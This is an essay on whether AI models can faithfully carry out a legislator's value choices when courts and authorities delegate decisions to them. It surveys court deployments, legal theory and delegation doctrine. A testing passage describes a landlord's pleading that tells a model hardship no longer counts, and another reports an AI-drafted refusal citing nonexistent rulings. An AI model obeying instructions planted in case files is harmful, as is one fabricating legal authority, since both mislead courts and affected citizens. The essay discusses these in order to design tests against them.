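# Delegating morally contested legal decisions to AI: can a model be a faithful agent of the legislator?

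## Delegation, advice and moral judgment in legal decisions

Delegating a legal decision means giving someone else the power to make it, or so much influence over it that they in effect make it. Judges and officials have long relied on clerks, experts and junior staff. Since about 2023, some have also used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A familiar danger is that a model invents a precedent. A less visible one is that it may bring value tendencies of its own into a case whose outcome depends on a value judgment, such as how much hardship is too much. This matters because in a democracy the basic value choices belong to the elected legislature (the legislator), and courts and authorities have to carry them out.

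Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, put moral dilemmas to three of OpenAI's GPT models and found the models considerably readier than human participants to sacrifice one life for several. They then instructed the models to decide on other principles, as a legislator might, but this only partly corrected the models' choices. Such results support the argument that courts should not rely on models in morally contested cases until somebody has shown that the models carry out the lawmaker's choices. Waiting has drawbacks, though, since the researchers themselves grant that machines tend to be cheaper, which could open the courts to more people, and that programmers can make them treat comparable cases alike.

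### What a statute settles and what it leaves open

A legislature cannot foresee every dispute, so it writes laws in general terms. A judge or official later decides whether those laws apply to the facts of a case and what follows. Judges must implement the legislature's choices, and in common-law countries also those courts have made in binding precedents, rather than decide as they personally think best.

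How much discretion people have in applying a provision depends on how the legislator has framed it. A *rule* sets a condition that anyone can check. If only people aged 18 or over may vote, the official at the polling station needs only a date of birth. The legislator has already made the value choice, and accepted that the rule excludes some well-informed 17-year-olds and admits some indifferent adults. A *standard* gives a consideration and leaves the threshold to whoever applies it. Where a statute grants relief from "undue hardship", the legislator has settled that people must bear some hardship, but only up to a point it has not fixed.

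*Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) cites research on human judges showing that rules constrain them more than standards do. Standards tend to leave judges less discretion over time, since later courts follow earlier rulings, but some discretion nearly always remains.

A hypothetical statute lets a court postpone an eviction if the tenant's hardship outweighs the landlord's legitimate interests. A 79-year-old tenant with a lung disease asks to stay another year after his lease has ended. His landlady wants the flat for her son, who has found work nearby and is sleeping on a friend's sofa.

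Such a case can be hard for different reasons. The parties' doctors may disagree about whether a move would endanger the man's health, which is a factual dispute that better evidence could end. Or he may be a subtenant, and the court must use definitions, the purpose of the statute and earlier rulings to work out whether the word "tenant" covers him. Even if the doctors agree, he is clearly a tenant and the landlady's plans are genuine, the court must still decide whether a year of security for the sick man outweighs the young man having to spend that year on a sofa. Two careful judges with the same file may disagree about that. The case is then *morally laden*, meaning that nobody can decide it from the facts and the wording alone, because it requires a contested value judgment.

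Real cases combine these difficulties. A judge can also state a value judgment as if it were a finding of fact ("the hardship is not serious"), so an outsider can easily mistake a case that involves moral judgment for an ordinary one.

### From summarising the file to deciding the case

A model can enter the eviction case at several points. Its most limited uses are condensing a file of several hundred pages, translating a letter or finding the medical report. Even a summary involves selection, and one that gives the rent arrears a paragraph and the lung disease half a line already slightly favours eviction. Quebec's courts restrict judges to uses close to these. According to Narcity's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (a Canadian Press report of September 2026), judges there may use generative AI to rephrase or translate text they have written themselves,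 or to locate information within specified sources. They may not use it to assess evidence, characterise facts or formulate the reasons for a decision.

When a judge delegates more and has the model draft the decision, it matters when she makes up her mind. If she first settles on nine months and then has the model write the reasons, she has weighed the hardship herself, however many pages the model adds. If the model proposes nine months and supplies a finished draft before she has formed a view, the weighing began with the model's proposal, even though she signs the decision. A one-line proposal can therefore contain more of the value judgment than twenty pages of reasons. It takes experiments to find out how strongly such proposals influence judges.

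In full delegation, the model's output is itself the order, and a human reviews it only if someone appeals. Anything short of that is a *decision aid*, a system that advises or drafts while a human formally decides. The South African judge Ingrid Opperman, quoted in ITWeb's *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, drew a similar distinction. She said a model may help a judge with her work, but it should not settle the matter or be the final check on whether the work is correct. But a judge who uses a decision aid and signs every draft unread has still delegated the decision in substance.

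### How language models work and where values enter

Governments have automated parts of their work for decades. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) gives the examples of traffic lights, which replaced policemen, and the software that tax administrations use to pick suspicious cases for audit. Adjudication was harder to automate. Engel and colleagues (2025) explain that only very simple cases can be reduced to a fixed set of if-then steps, because neither the facts nor the law's expectations are precisely defined. Language models can handle loosely defined tasks, so their use in adjudication is now a realistic possibility.

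A model predicts the next token (typically a word) in a text, adds it and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, which Engel describes as essentially the part of the Internet that is not behind paywalls. Later, people judge its answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers these people prefer. Companies usually do not publish this feedback. They also add "guardrails" meant to block criminal use and anything else they consider inappropriate. The user's input is the *prompt*; in the eviction case, it might contain the statute, the file and a request for a proposal.

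A value tendency can enter at each of these stages. A model might pick up attitudes to landlords from training text written in countries with quite different housing law. Raters who prefer compassionate answers could teach it to favour postponement, and a guardrail against harmful advice could keep it from ever recommending that a sick man lose his home. The wording of the court's prompt can also affect the answer, for example if it asks whether the tenant has proved his hardship rather than whether the landlady can wait.

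In their 2026 study of legal doctrine, Engel and colleagues see little reason to suspect that anyone has deliberately programmed general-purpose models to favour particular plaintiffs or defendants. But they cite research documenting gender, racial and ideological biases in models, which can come from training data or from fine-tuning (further training on narrower material).

The choice of supplier can matter a good deal. Engel reports an experiment in which four models faced three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In one dilemma, all four chose the sacrifice more often than people did. In the other two, Claude seldom chose it, while Gemini, Llama and Mistral often did. These dilemmas are far from housing law, and the results don't indicate which side any of the models would favour in an eviction. But they make it hard to maintain that a court can buy a morally neutral model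 off the shelf.

Engel considers experiments effectively the only way to learn how a leading model behaves, because its inner workings are opaque. He adds that the human brain is at least as opaque, but that people have had thousands of years to get used to human decision-makers.

A model normally picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called "temperature" controls how much. The same eviction file could therefore give the tenant nine months in one run and nothing in the next, so Engel and colleagues put each of their dilemmas to the models between 25 and 100 times. Companies also replace their models. The three GPT models in that experiment reacted differently to the same instructions, so a court that has tested one version cannot assume that the next will behave the same way.

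### Present use in courts and public authorities

Shenzhen, in southern China, has one of the largest deployments, a system based on language models that its courts introduced in 2024. SRIBD, the court's research partner, reports in *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field* that the system has since assisted in more than 600,000 cases. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* gives the court's own figures for 2025, which were 744 cases per judge, 249 more than the year before. These numbers measure throughput, not whether the additional judgments carried out the law as faithfully as the earlier ones.

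Formally, the Shenzhen system advises judges. *How do judges use large language models?* (2024), a case study in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*, describes a fixed order in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning for it and the judge revises the text. On that account, the judge does the weighing. Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency* describes a wider role, in which the system identifies the key issues, retrieves similar judgments and flags inconsistencies during the hearing, so it can shape what the judge sees before she decides. In the same article, the president of the Shenzhen court insists that the judge makes the ruling. The guidelines that the court issued with its partners also prohibit giving adjudicative power to AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own.

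In 2023 another Chinese court, the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court, tried out AI-drafted rulings in disputes over loans, labour and housing leases, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings... Chinese Courts Claim "70% Accuracy"*. The housing lease disputes are close to the eviction example.

In Los Angeles County, an AI model can draft a ruling before the judge has taken a position. *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that half a dozen civil judges began testing Learned Hand, a tool that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, in early 2026. The judges must review and edit a draft before they adopt it. The court's spokesman compares the tool to the research attorneys and clerks who have always helped judges. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, finds the same comparison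 worrying, because a clerk's suggestion already has great influence when the judge hears it before taking a position.

Abu Dhabi has gone further, using AI in criminal law. On 28 September 2026 its Judicial Department launched a "Judicial Assistant" for prosecutors and criminal courts, which analyses certain types of cases, recommends decisions and drafts judgments. A report by the state news agency WAM, *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026), describes the recommendations as non-binding and the final decision as the human's. Of the court systems described here, this one comes nearest to the far end of the range, because the model recommends the outcome itself.

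Israel is equipping its whole judiciary with an AI tool. The business daily Globes reports in *השופטים יקבלו כלי חדש שיסייע לעבודתם. הוא יפחית את העומס?* that 1,650 judges and legal assistants are about to receive "Chat HaMishpat", which is built on Google's Gemini, summarises pleadings and testimony, and compares expert opinions. The courts' head of innovation says that it should free judges from technical work without interfering with their discretion. An earlier Globes article, *האולם הדיגיטלי יוצא לדרך*, also lists help with writing the judgment among its functions. The tool is a decision aid in either case, but how close it comes to the value judgment depends on which functions a judge uses.

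On 9 October 2026, the judiciary of England and Wales committed itself to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making" (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes a further condition, that AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial discretion. Pilots there have covered transcription and document analysis. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, on a point where he said he already knew the answer. Already knowing the answer is a sensible safeguard when AI summarises settled law, but it helps less in a morally laden case, where there may be no agreed answer to check the draft against.

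None of these courts lets a model decide alone. Engel and colleagues mention traces of outright delegation in Brazil, China, India, Alaska and the Netherlands, but they too say that, for now, models in court are decision aids.

Public authorities receive less attention, although their officials also apply standards such as "undue hardship". *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is a comparison of 39 models by staff of the Bundesdruckerei, a Berlin company that works with public institutions. It reports that German authorities use models to summarise policy documents, answer questions about legal texts and automate services. These are mostly supporting tasks, but *MÖVE* also reports that agencies often choose a model because of media coverage or its country of origin, without testing it systematically. One criterion in the comparison is agreement with German constitutional values,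 which an agency that chooses this way would not have examined.

An Israeli case shows how such use can go wrong. The municipality of Ramat Gan refused to provide transport for a child with special needs, citing a ministry directive and court rulings that did not exist. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Верховный суд запретил государству делегировать ИИ принятие решений по обращениям граждан*, the Supreme Court ordered the municipality to pay the parent 30,000 shekels. Justice Noam Sohlberg warned that most citizens cannot check an AI-written refusal and simply accept it, so few of these decisions reach a court. His colleague Gila Canfy-Steinitz added that an authority that leaves a decision to an AI platform may in some cases be unlawfully abandoning its powers, and that a merely formal human check does not cure this. The child's parent caught the error because it was possible to check whether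 the directive existed. If the letter had cited real provisions but given the family's hardship too little weight, checking the citations would not have revealed the problem.

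## What it means to be a faithful agent of the legislator

Lawyers often describe the legislator as a *principal*, who gives a task and holds the authority, and the court as an *agent*, who acts on the principal's behalf. A *faithful agent* decides as the principal's instructions require, even where she would have chosen otherwise. On this view, a court that gives a sick tenant's hardship too little weight has gone wrong only if the legislator had settled how much it should count. Engel and colleagues see judges and administrators as "faithful agents of the polity" who must not make policy without authorisation.

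The phrase "faithful agent" is common in American debates about how courts should read statutes. Easterbrook (2010), then the chief judge of a federal appeals court, argued in *Judges as Honest Agents* that a judge must carry out the policy of the legislature that enacted the statute, even if the current legislature would prefer a different one. In his view, judges have secure tenure so that they can keep applying rules even if the public turns against them.

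Calabresi, in *Being honest about being honest agents* (2010), agreed, but separated interpreting a statute from *construing* it. Courts have long construed statutes, for example by reading them in ways that avoid a constitutional question. Calabresi holds that interpretation always looks backward and requires an honest agent. Courts have a wider power only if somebody has delegated it to them, and he thinks such delegation can sometimes be sensible and constitutional.

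Notice & Comment's *Faithful agent theories of interpretation* argues that the phrase "faithful agent" is imprecise because agents come in many forms. A courier only has to deliver the parcel, while an estate agent bargains on the owner's behalf. We can tell whether a judge or a model is faithful only if we know where to find the instruction and how much freedom it leaves.

### Text, intention and purpose

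Textualists look for the instruction in the enacted words, as a reasonable reader would understand them. Intentionalists look for what the lawmakers meant, and purposivists for the aim they wanted the statute to serve. These approaches can lead to different results. Suppose the tenant in the eviction case is healthy, but his partner, who lives with him and is not on the lease, has the lung disease. The statute refers to "the tenant's hardship". A textualist might well conclude that the partner's illness does not count. An intentionalist might find a committee report about protecting "households" and include her. A purposivist who thinks the lawmakers wanted to prevent moves that endanger people's health would probably include her too, even though she is not on the lease.

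According to Notice & Comment, textualists and purposivists both want to implement the legislature's will and disagree only about the method. Gluck (2025) doubts that this still describes the US Supreme Court, which has turned from what Congress intended to how ordinary people would understand a statute's words. She considers this shift inconsistent with the traditional faithful-agent view.

A common objection to looking for the lawmakers' intention is that a legislature of several hundred people does not have one. Some members may have voted for the eviction statute to protect the sick, others in return for support on a tax bill, and others because their party told them to. Even their preferences about the statute itself may not produce a consistent majority ranking. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about whether courts should postpone evictions for illness only (A), for illness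 or a child's schooling (B), or for any serious hardship (C). One group ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two groups then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever version parliament enacts, a majority would have preferred another, and the order of the votes may determine which one passes.

Defenders of legislative intention reply that people can share an intention without sharing a motive, just as two owners can sign the same contract of sale for different reasons. All the members who vote for a bill mean to give its text legal force, as competent readers will understand it. Members also rely on explanations from committees and sponsors, which gives courts some evidence of what the chamber accepted. Textualists conclude instead that courts should stop asking what anyone had in mind, because parliament passed only the text. Purposivists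 can often infer a statute's aim from its structure without knowing anybody's motives.

These replies are more convincing on questions parliament settled than on those it left open. All three groups accepted that illness counts, but they may never have agreed on how it compares with a year on a sofa. A judge who claims to have found a shared view on that is probably relying on her own.

A court that tells a model to "apply the legislator's choice" therefore still has to specify where the model should look for that choice. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the interpretive method, such as textualism or purposivism, among the decisions that designers face. In the example of the sick partner, the choice of method decides the case. If a software company sets the method in an unpublished default, it settles a question on which judges disagree.

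Human judges also sometimes go beyond the legislator's choices. American courts use *substantive canons*, presumptions for or against a particular kind of outcome, such as the one that favours the defendant when a criminal statute is ambiguous. MacPhee (2026) summarises an argument by Benjamin Eidelson and Matthew Stephenson that textualists cannot consistently use such canons, because textualism rests on the claim that courts should be the legislature's faithful agents. A model that leans towards tenants in doubtful cases has much the same effect as a pro-tenant canon, except that nobody has announced the preference and the landlady's lawyer cannot argue against it.

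### Delegates, trustees and open standards

Political theorists distinguish a *delegate*, who does as her principals tell her, from a *trustee*, who uses her own judgment about what is best for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) quotes Edmund Burke's 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, where he said that a representative betrays voters if he sacrifices his judgment to their opinion.

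The official who checks a voter's date of birth is purely a delegate. Someone applying an open standard such as "hardship" is partly a delegate and partly a trustee. The judge in the eviction case may not ignore the tenant's illness because she believes in freedom of contract, nor may she treat every inconvenience as hardship. On these points she is a delegate. Within those limits, the statute leaves the weighing to her, so she has to use judgment as a trustee would. But she should use it to further the statute's aims, not her own idea of good housing policy.

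A model's own tendencies can influence the result most when it acts as a trustee. Fulay and colleagues had four models vote on policy proposals on behalf of 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well each option would serve the voter in the short and long term, and the researchers calculated the vote from these estimates. They also recorded each model's default position when no voter was specified.

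On contested issues, giving more weight to the long term moved the trustee votes towards that default. Agreement with it rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On issues where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the votes moved towards the experts' view. But the models' defaults matched that view on all of these issues, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models judged better or just followed their defaults more closely. These are older models, and they acted for a single voter, not a parliament. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about asking a model what would be best for the tenant and the landlady in the long run.

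Legal philosophers disagree about what should guide a judge when the rules don't settle a case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares three of their answers with methods for training AI. H. L. A. Hart held that legal words have a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe, where judges must make a fresh choice between competing interests. Ronald Dworkin wanted the judge to discard readings that do not fit the important precedents, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Cass Sunstein prefers analogies with decided cases, because people who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular outcome. In the eviction case, Dworkin's judge would look for the principle that best justifies tenancy law as a whole, and Sunstein's might start from an earlier ruling that gave a tenant with heart disease nine months.

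AI developers cannot foresee every request, just as a parliament cannot foresee every dispute. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, developers train a model on feedback that applies a written list of principles, which Caputo likens to Dworkin's approach. *Case-based reasoning* uses a collection of judged examples and is closer to Sunstein's. Caputo finds each incomplete. A model given only the word "fair" uses whatever meaning it learned in training, and examples alone do not show which similarities matter. He suggests combining the two methods by having members of the public choose principles and then judge sample applications. A court could similarly give a model the hardship clause and a set of rulings on it.

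The comparison has limits. Dworkin's judge rejects readings that express no principle of justice, but a model in its first stage of training absorbs the patterns in its data without this filter. Kolt and colleagues also think AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgments that good analogies require, though they expect the systems to improve.

### Agreement is not fidelity

A court tests two models on 100 eviction files. Experienced judges agree that the statute requires postponement in 70 of them, and both models postpone eviction in exactly those 70. The test does not reveal that only one model applies the statute. The other learned from its raters to side with people who are ill, and would have reached the same results without the statute.

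Parliament then reverses the weighting. Landlords who need a home for close family now prevail unless moving would endanger the tenant's life, and the judges agree that only 20 of the 70 tenants still qualify for postponement. The model that followed the statute postpones in those 20 cases, while the other still postpones in all 70 and gets 50 of them wrong.

A model agrees with a law when its decisions match what that law requires. Fidelity also depends on what the model would decide if the law were different. Let *d(c, L)* be a model's decision in case *c* under law *L*, and *r(c, L)* the decision that law requires. Under the old law, *L₁*, both models satisfy *d(c, L₁) = r(c, L₁)* in every case. Under the amended law, *L₂*, only the faithful model satisfies *d(c, L₂) = r(c, L₂)* in every case. *Responsiveness* is how far a model's decisions change in the right direction when the instruction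 changes. The faithful model makes all 50 required changes, and the other makes none.

Human judges face this test regularly. Caputo writes that when Congress passes a law to overturn a court's decision, it corrects how the court extended the law, and courts can reason from that correction in later cases. He also cites the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah, who holds that the core of a system of precedent is that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with.

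The reversal test needs safeguards. A model that changed sides whenever anyone told it to would pass, but it might also obey a landlord's lawyer who wrote in a pleading that hardship no longer counts. Testers should therefore check that the model disregards instructions from people who have no authority to change the law, and that its decisions stay the same in cases the amendment does not affect.

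### Other ways to test fidelity

Engel and colleagues explain that German constitutional law absolutely bars the state from weighing lives against each other, which is why the Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft. An agent can follow an absolute prohibition by ignoring everything on the other side. The hardship clause, by contrast, requires balancing, so either side's circumstances must be able to change the result. A tester can make the tenant's illness gradually milder, or the landlady's need more urgent, and check whether the decision changes at some point and whether that point is consistent with earlier rulings. A model that postpones in every version is applying its own fixed rule instead of balancing.

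Faithful agents also treat like cases alike. The outcome should stay the same if a tester changes the parties' names, puts the landlady's statement first or runs the same file twice. Establishing which cases are alike can be harder. Caputo quotes Sunstein's observation that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, so an analogy needs some theory of which similarities are relevant. The tenant's age may matter because it affects how well he would cope with a move, but his nationality should not. Testers have to take such distinctions from the statute and the case law, because a model can consistently base its decisions on the wrong features.

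The stated reasons must also be the ones that produced the decision. If a model's draft gives the lung disease as the decisive factor, then removing the disease from the file should change the result. If it doesn't, the decision probably rested on something else. Human judges also rationalise after the fact, a problem that Caputo thinks neither Dworkin nor Sunstein solved. Models are easier to examine for this because a tester can run one on hundreds of altered files, while nobody can make a judge forget a case and decide it again with one fact changed.

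Sometimes the law does not settle a question, and a faithful agent should say so instead of inventing an instruction. *Statutes’ Domains and Judges’ Prerogatives* revisits a 1983 article in which Easterbrook asked when a court should interpret a statute and when it should hold that the statute does not apply. A judge normally has to decide the dispute either way, but a decision aid can return the question to her. Engel and colleagues compare the refusals of GPT-3.5, the oldest model they tested, with the "passive virtues", Alexander Bickel's term for the ways judges avoid ruling on controversial questions, for example by finding that the plaintiff lacks standing. A refusal can alert the judge that a case is hard, but an aid that refuses too often is not a reliable agent. Testers could give the aid a mix of cases that the statute settles and cases that it leaves open, then count missed warnings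 and false alarms.

### What binds judges, and what could bind a model

Legal systems rely on institutions to keep judges faithful to the legislator, rather than on selecting judges with the right moral views. Engel and colleagues point out that judges and administrators often undergo no screening for such views. Statutes bind judges, higher courts correct them on appeal, and published reasons let others criticise them. According to *The Role of the Judge* (2006), English judges traditionally did all their work in public so that others could monitor their behaviour, and gave their opinions one after another without deliberating in private.

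A court can easily put a statute into a model's prompt, but only experiments can establish how far the text then governs the model's decisions. Appeals constrain a model less than they constrain a judge. A higher court can overturn a decision that a model drafted, which helps the losing party. But while a judge who reads the ruling can decide the next case differently, a model will usually decide as before unless someone retrains it or adds the ruling to its instructions. A model also has no career or reputation that a reversal could damage. It can write reasons for publication in any quantity, but they constrain it only if they match what drives its decisions.

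Leaving out moral screening is harder to justify for models than for judges. A country's judges hold different views, so one who leans towards tenants may have a colleague who leans towards landlords, and appeals can even out some of the differences. If every court used the same model, as Israel's judiciary may soon do with its Gemini-based tool, any tendency in the model could affect all of them. Screening a model is also more practical. Questioning judges about their moral convictions could threaten their independence, but testing a model on thousands of invented cases would not.

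### Obeying the law and exercising public power

Much of the research on law and AI concerns private assistants. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) imagines a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, for the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race. The highest-rated hotel with a vacancy charges $1,000, but an equally good one in neighbouring Indianapolis costs much less. Boeglin thinks existing law already contains much of what an assistant needs to handle this request. Under agency law, it should serve the user rather than the developer, who might earn a higher commission on another room. The background understandings of contract law help it work out what the user meant, and criminal law forbids blackmailing the hotelier for a discount.

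Kolt and colleagues call this field *legal alignment*. It covers building AI systems that comply with legal rules, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide their decisions, and using legal concepts to make them more trustworthy. One proposal is that an AI system should follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place, whether or not those rules legally apply to the system. Another, which they associate with Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who wrote *Law-Following AI*, is to amend the law to impose duties on AI systems themselves. Kolt and colleagues argue that laws from accountable public institutions have a legitimacy that company-written policies lack, but they regard compliance with the law as a minimum, not a complete solution.

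The hotel assistant's user sets its goal, and the law limits how it may pursue that goal. In court, the law also sets the goal, and the model's principal is the legislator rather than the judge who types the prompt. A model could deceive nobody, respect everyone's privacy and comply with every anti-discrimination law, and still be unfaithful to the legislator by giving the tenant's hardship too little weight. A private person can also delegate a hotel booking simply because she wants to, whereas a court or public authority holds its power only under the law and needs a legal basis to delegate any of it.

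## When public law allows a decision to be delegated

A judge who wanted to hand the eviction case to a model would need the legislator's permission, and the legislator could give it only within constitutional limits. Legal systems set these limits differently. Some accept a decision if a human formally has the last word, while others consider how much that human relies on the machine in practice.

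### Germany's chain from the voters to the official

Engel explains that under German constitutional law, every exercise of public power should ideally trace back to the people in two ways, through the content of the decision and through the person who makes it.

The content of the decision has to come from the legislator, whom the voters elect. An authority needs explicit authorisation in a statute to interfere with someone's freedom or property, so a housing office can't order a tenant out of his flat merely because that would be sensible policy.

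Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Wesentlichkeitstheorie* ("essentiality doctrine"), parliament must also settle the essential questions itself in the statute, above all those that affect fundamental rights. In a 1978 case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, the court held that only parliament could decide whether Germany should permit nuclear power at all. But it let the authorities work out which precautions the "state of science and technology" required, because figures fixed in a statute would soon have become outdated. A statute may therefore use open standards, and the hardship clause would probably satisfy the doctrine.

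Whether software may apply such a clause could itself be an essential question. The court came close to addressing it in February 2023, when it ruled against provisions in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police analyse pooled data automatically. It held that the legislator itself must set the basic limits on the data and the methods. The judges warned that self-learning systems can drift from what humans programmed until the state loses control of them, and that third parties might manipulate software from private companies or foreign states unnoticed.

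The second requirement is that only public officials exercise public power, and that each official's appointment can be traced back through the government to parliament. Parliament elects the head of government, who chooses the ministers, whose ministries appoint the officials. A model breaks this chain because nobody has appointed it. An authority buys it, and a purchase does not subject it to an official's duty to follow lawful instructions or to disciplinary proceedings.

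An official keeps the chain intact if she weighs the hardship herself and uses the model only to find earlier rulings. But if she signs whatever the model proposes, the chain leads to someone who did not really make the decision.

A precise statute might make up for the missing appointment. In a 1995 decision on staff representation in Schleswig-Holstein, the Constitutional Court asked whether both kinds of legitimacy are sufficient together, so strength in one can partly offset weakness in the other. This supports using machines in simple cases. If parliament has fixed the voting age, the statute almost entirely determines the result, and it hardly matters whether a person or a machine checks the date of birth. The hardship clause gives much less guidance, so the result depends more on the person weighing the case.

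The German legislator drew a similar line in section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017. An authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", an area where courts accept the authority's own evaluation. A decision can involve neither and still require a contested value judgment. German courts usually review an authority's reading of terms like "hardship" in full, so the authority has no margin in the technical sense, even though the reading is morally contested. For the courts, Article 92 of the Basic Law entrusts judicial power to "the judges", which German scholars generally take to mean human beings.

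Engel adds that private bodies may sometimes exercise delegated powers, but only with an explicit justification, such as superior expertise. A software company can claim expertise in building models, but it would find it harder to claim expertise in moral judgments such as how to weigh a lung disease against a year on a sofa.

### Intelligible principles and private helpers in the United States

American law limits both how much Congress may leave undecided and who may receive the power to decide it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered both limits in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions from telecommunications carriers and use them to subsidise services for rural and poor customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The campaign group Consumers' Research objected that Congress had set no limit on how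 much the FCC could raise, but it lost by six votes to three.

The Court applied its long-standing "intelligible principle" test, which requires Congress to make clear the general policy and the limits of the power it delegates. The FCC may collect only what is "sufficient", which the majority read as setting both a minimum and a maximum, and it may subsidise only services that are essential, affordable and widely used. Within those limits it can choose, for instance, between making a service cheaper for some people and extending it to more of them, and the majority saw no constitutional problem in such balancing.

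A hardship clause would very likely pass this test too. But the Court also expects standards that let courts and the public determine whether an agency has followed the law, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund*. If a model does the weighing, somebody must be able to tell whether it followed the statute or its own tendencies.

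A commentary at Notice & Comment suggests that the lenient test survived because the Court now restrains agencies in other ways. The Court no longer defers to their readings of ambiguous statutes, and it requires clear authorisation from Congress on "major questions" of great economic or political importance. An agency that moved all its hardship cases to models without a clear mandate might have trouble meeting that requirement.

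The limits on private delegates matter because private companies build the leading models. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Four years later it upheld a statute that let boards of coal companies propose prices to a government agency, which could approve, reject or change them. The FCC likewise relied on a private non-profit company to project the costs and revenues of its universal service fund. Consumers' Research complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the projections. The Court answered that it is enough that such advice cannot take effect without the agency's approval, however rarely the agency revises it.

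On its face, this reasoning would cover an official who signs every draft a model gives her. But the company in this case only added up the carriers' own revenue figures and estimated costs under detailed FCC rules. It had no power to make policy, and it had to ask the FCC whenever a rule was unclear. A model that proposes nine months for the sick tenant has resolved the unclear rule itself. The ruling also concerns agencies, whereas a court that handed its cases to a model would have to comply with the constitutional guarantee of due process, which gives people a right to fair procedures when the state takes away their liberty or property.

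### Is an algorithm more like a thermometer or an official?

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argued that algorithms can satisfy the American rules on delegation. They wrote before today's language models, about machine-learning systems that forecast measurable outcomes. Somebody has to give such a system an *objective function*, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. Because courts have accepted instructions as vague as acting in the "public interest", Coglianese and Lehr conclude that courts would have to accept a goal precise enough for a computer.

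They also see three differences between an algorithm and a private delegate. First, an algorithm optimises what officials specify, whereas a coal company that regulates its rivals has interests of its own. Second, officials can reject the algorithm's output, change its specifications or switch it off. Third, an algorithm resembles a measuring instrument, and food-safety officials who use a thermometer when deciding how cold fish must be have not delegated the decision to it. In 2004 a federal appeals court allowed the FCC to rely on audience measurements from Arbitron, a private company, because the FCC still decided whether a merger of radio stations served the public interest.

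In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) suggested that algorithms might prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than officials, who can neglect their instructions or give in to an industry's pressure. He cites a study of one Social Security Administration office where the 15 most active judges granted disability benefits at rates ranging from under 10% to over 90%. The judges were applying the same law, so many applicants' results probably depended on which judge heard them. Coglianese also expects legislators to state their goals more clearly because algorithms need precise ones.

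But a thermometer only measures the temperature, and somebody else has to decide how warm is too warm. In the eviction case nobody has set a comparable limit, so a model that proposes nine months is setting it. Coglianese and Lehr say that machine-learning algorithms cannot directly make the normative choices in a rule. The Arbitron case is as consistent with this objection as with their argument, since the FCC had kept the value judgment for itself.

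Their claim that officials specify the goal also fits language models poorly. When a court buys a model, the vendor's data, raters and guardrails have already shaped its tendencies. The vendor, unlike the model, has commercial interests. Engel warns that if legislators relied on such models to draft rules, some of their power would shift to private companies. He adds that almost all the serious contenders are American or Chinese, and that nobody knows how much the two governments have influenced the design.

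Requiring a precise goal can also move the decision to someone without a mandate. To express hardship as an objective function, somebody must decide how many months of sleeping on a sofa outweigh a given risk to a sick man's health. Parliament may have left this open because no answer had a majority. If it does not decide, an agency or a programmer will choose the number. Carnat cites Danielle Citron's related 2008 argument that automated systems are in effect delegations of rulemaking power, and considers it even more relevant now that judges have used ChatGPT.

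Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026), in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, object to letting a single proprietary model decide on regulations, partly because the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached the decision. They would prefer a system in which a separate AI agent represents each affected group and a published method combines the groups' preferences. A human regulator would then receive a recommendation and could trace how it was reached. Choosing the method is itself a value judgment, as they stress, but publishing the method would make that judgment visible.

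Coglianese worries instead that people won't be listened to. American courts decide how much procedure someone is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Automation could bring fewer errors and lower costs, so it should do well on this test, which gives almost no weight to being listened to. He proposes a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision, because the latter could preserve human errors and biases. The sick tenant might then get a conversation with an official even if a machine decided his case.

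### Self-learning algorithms in France

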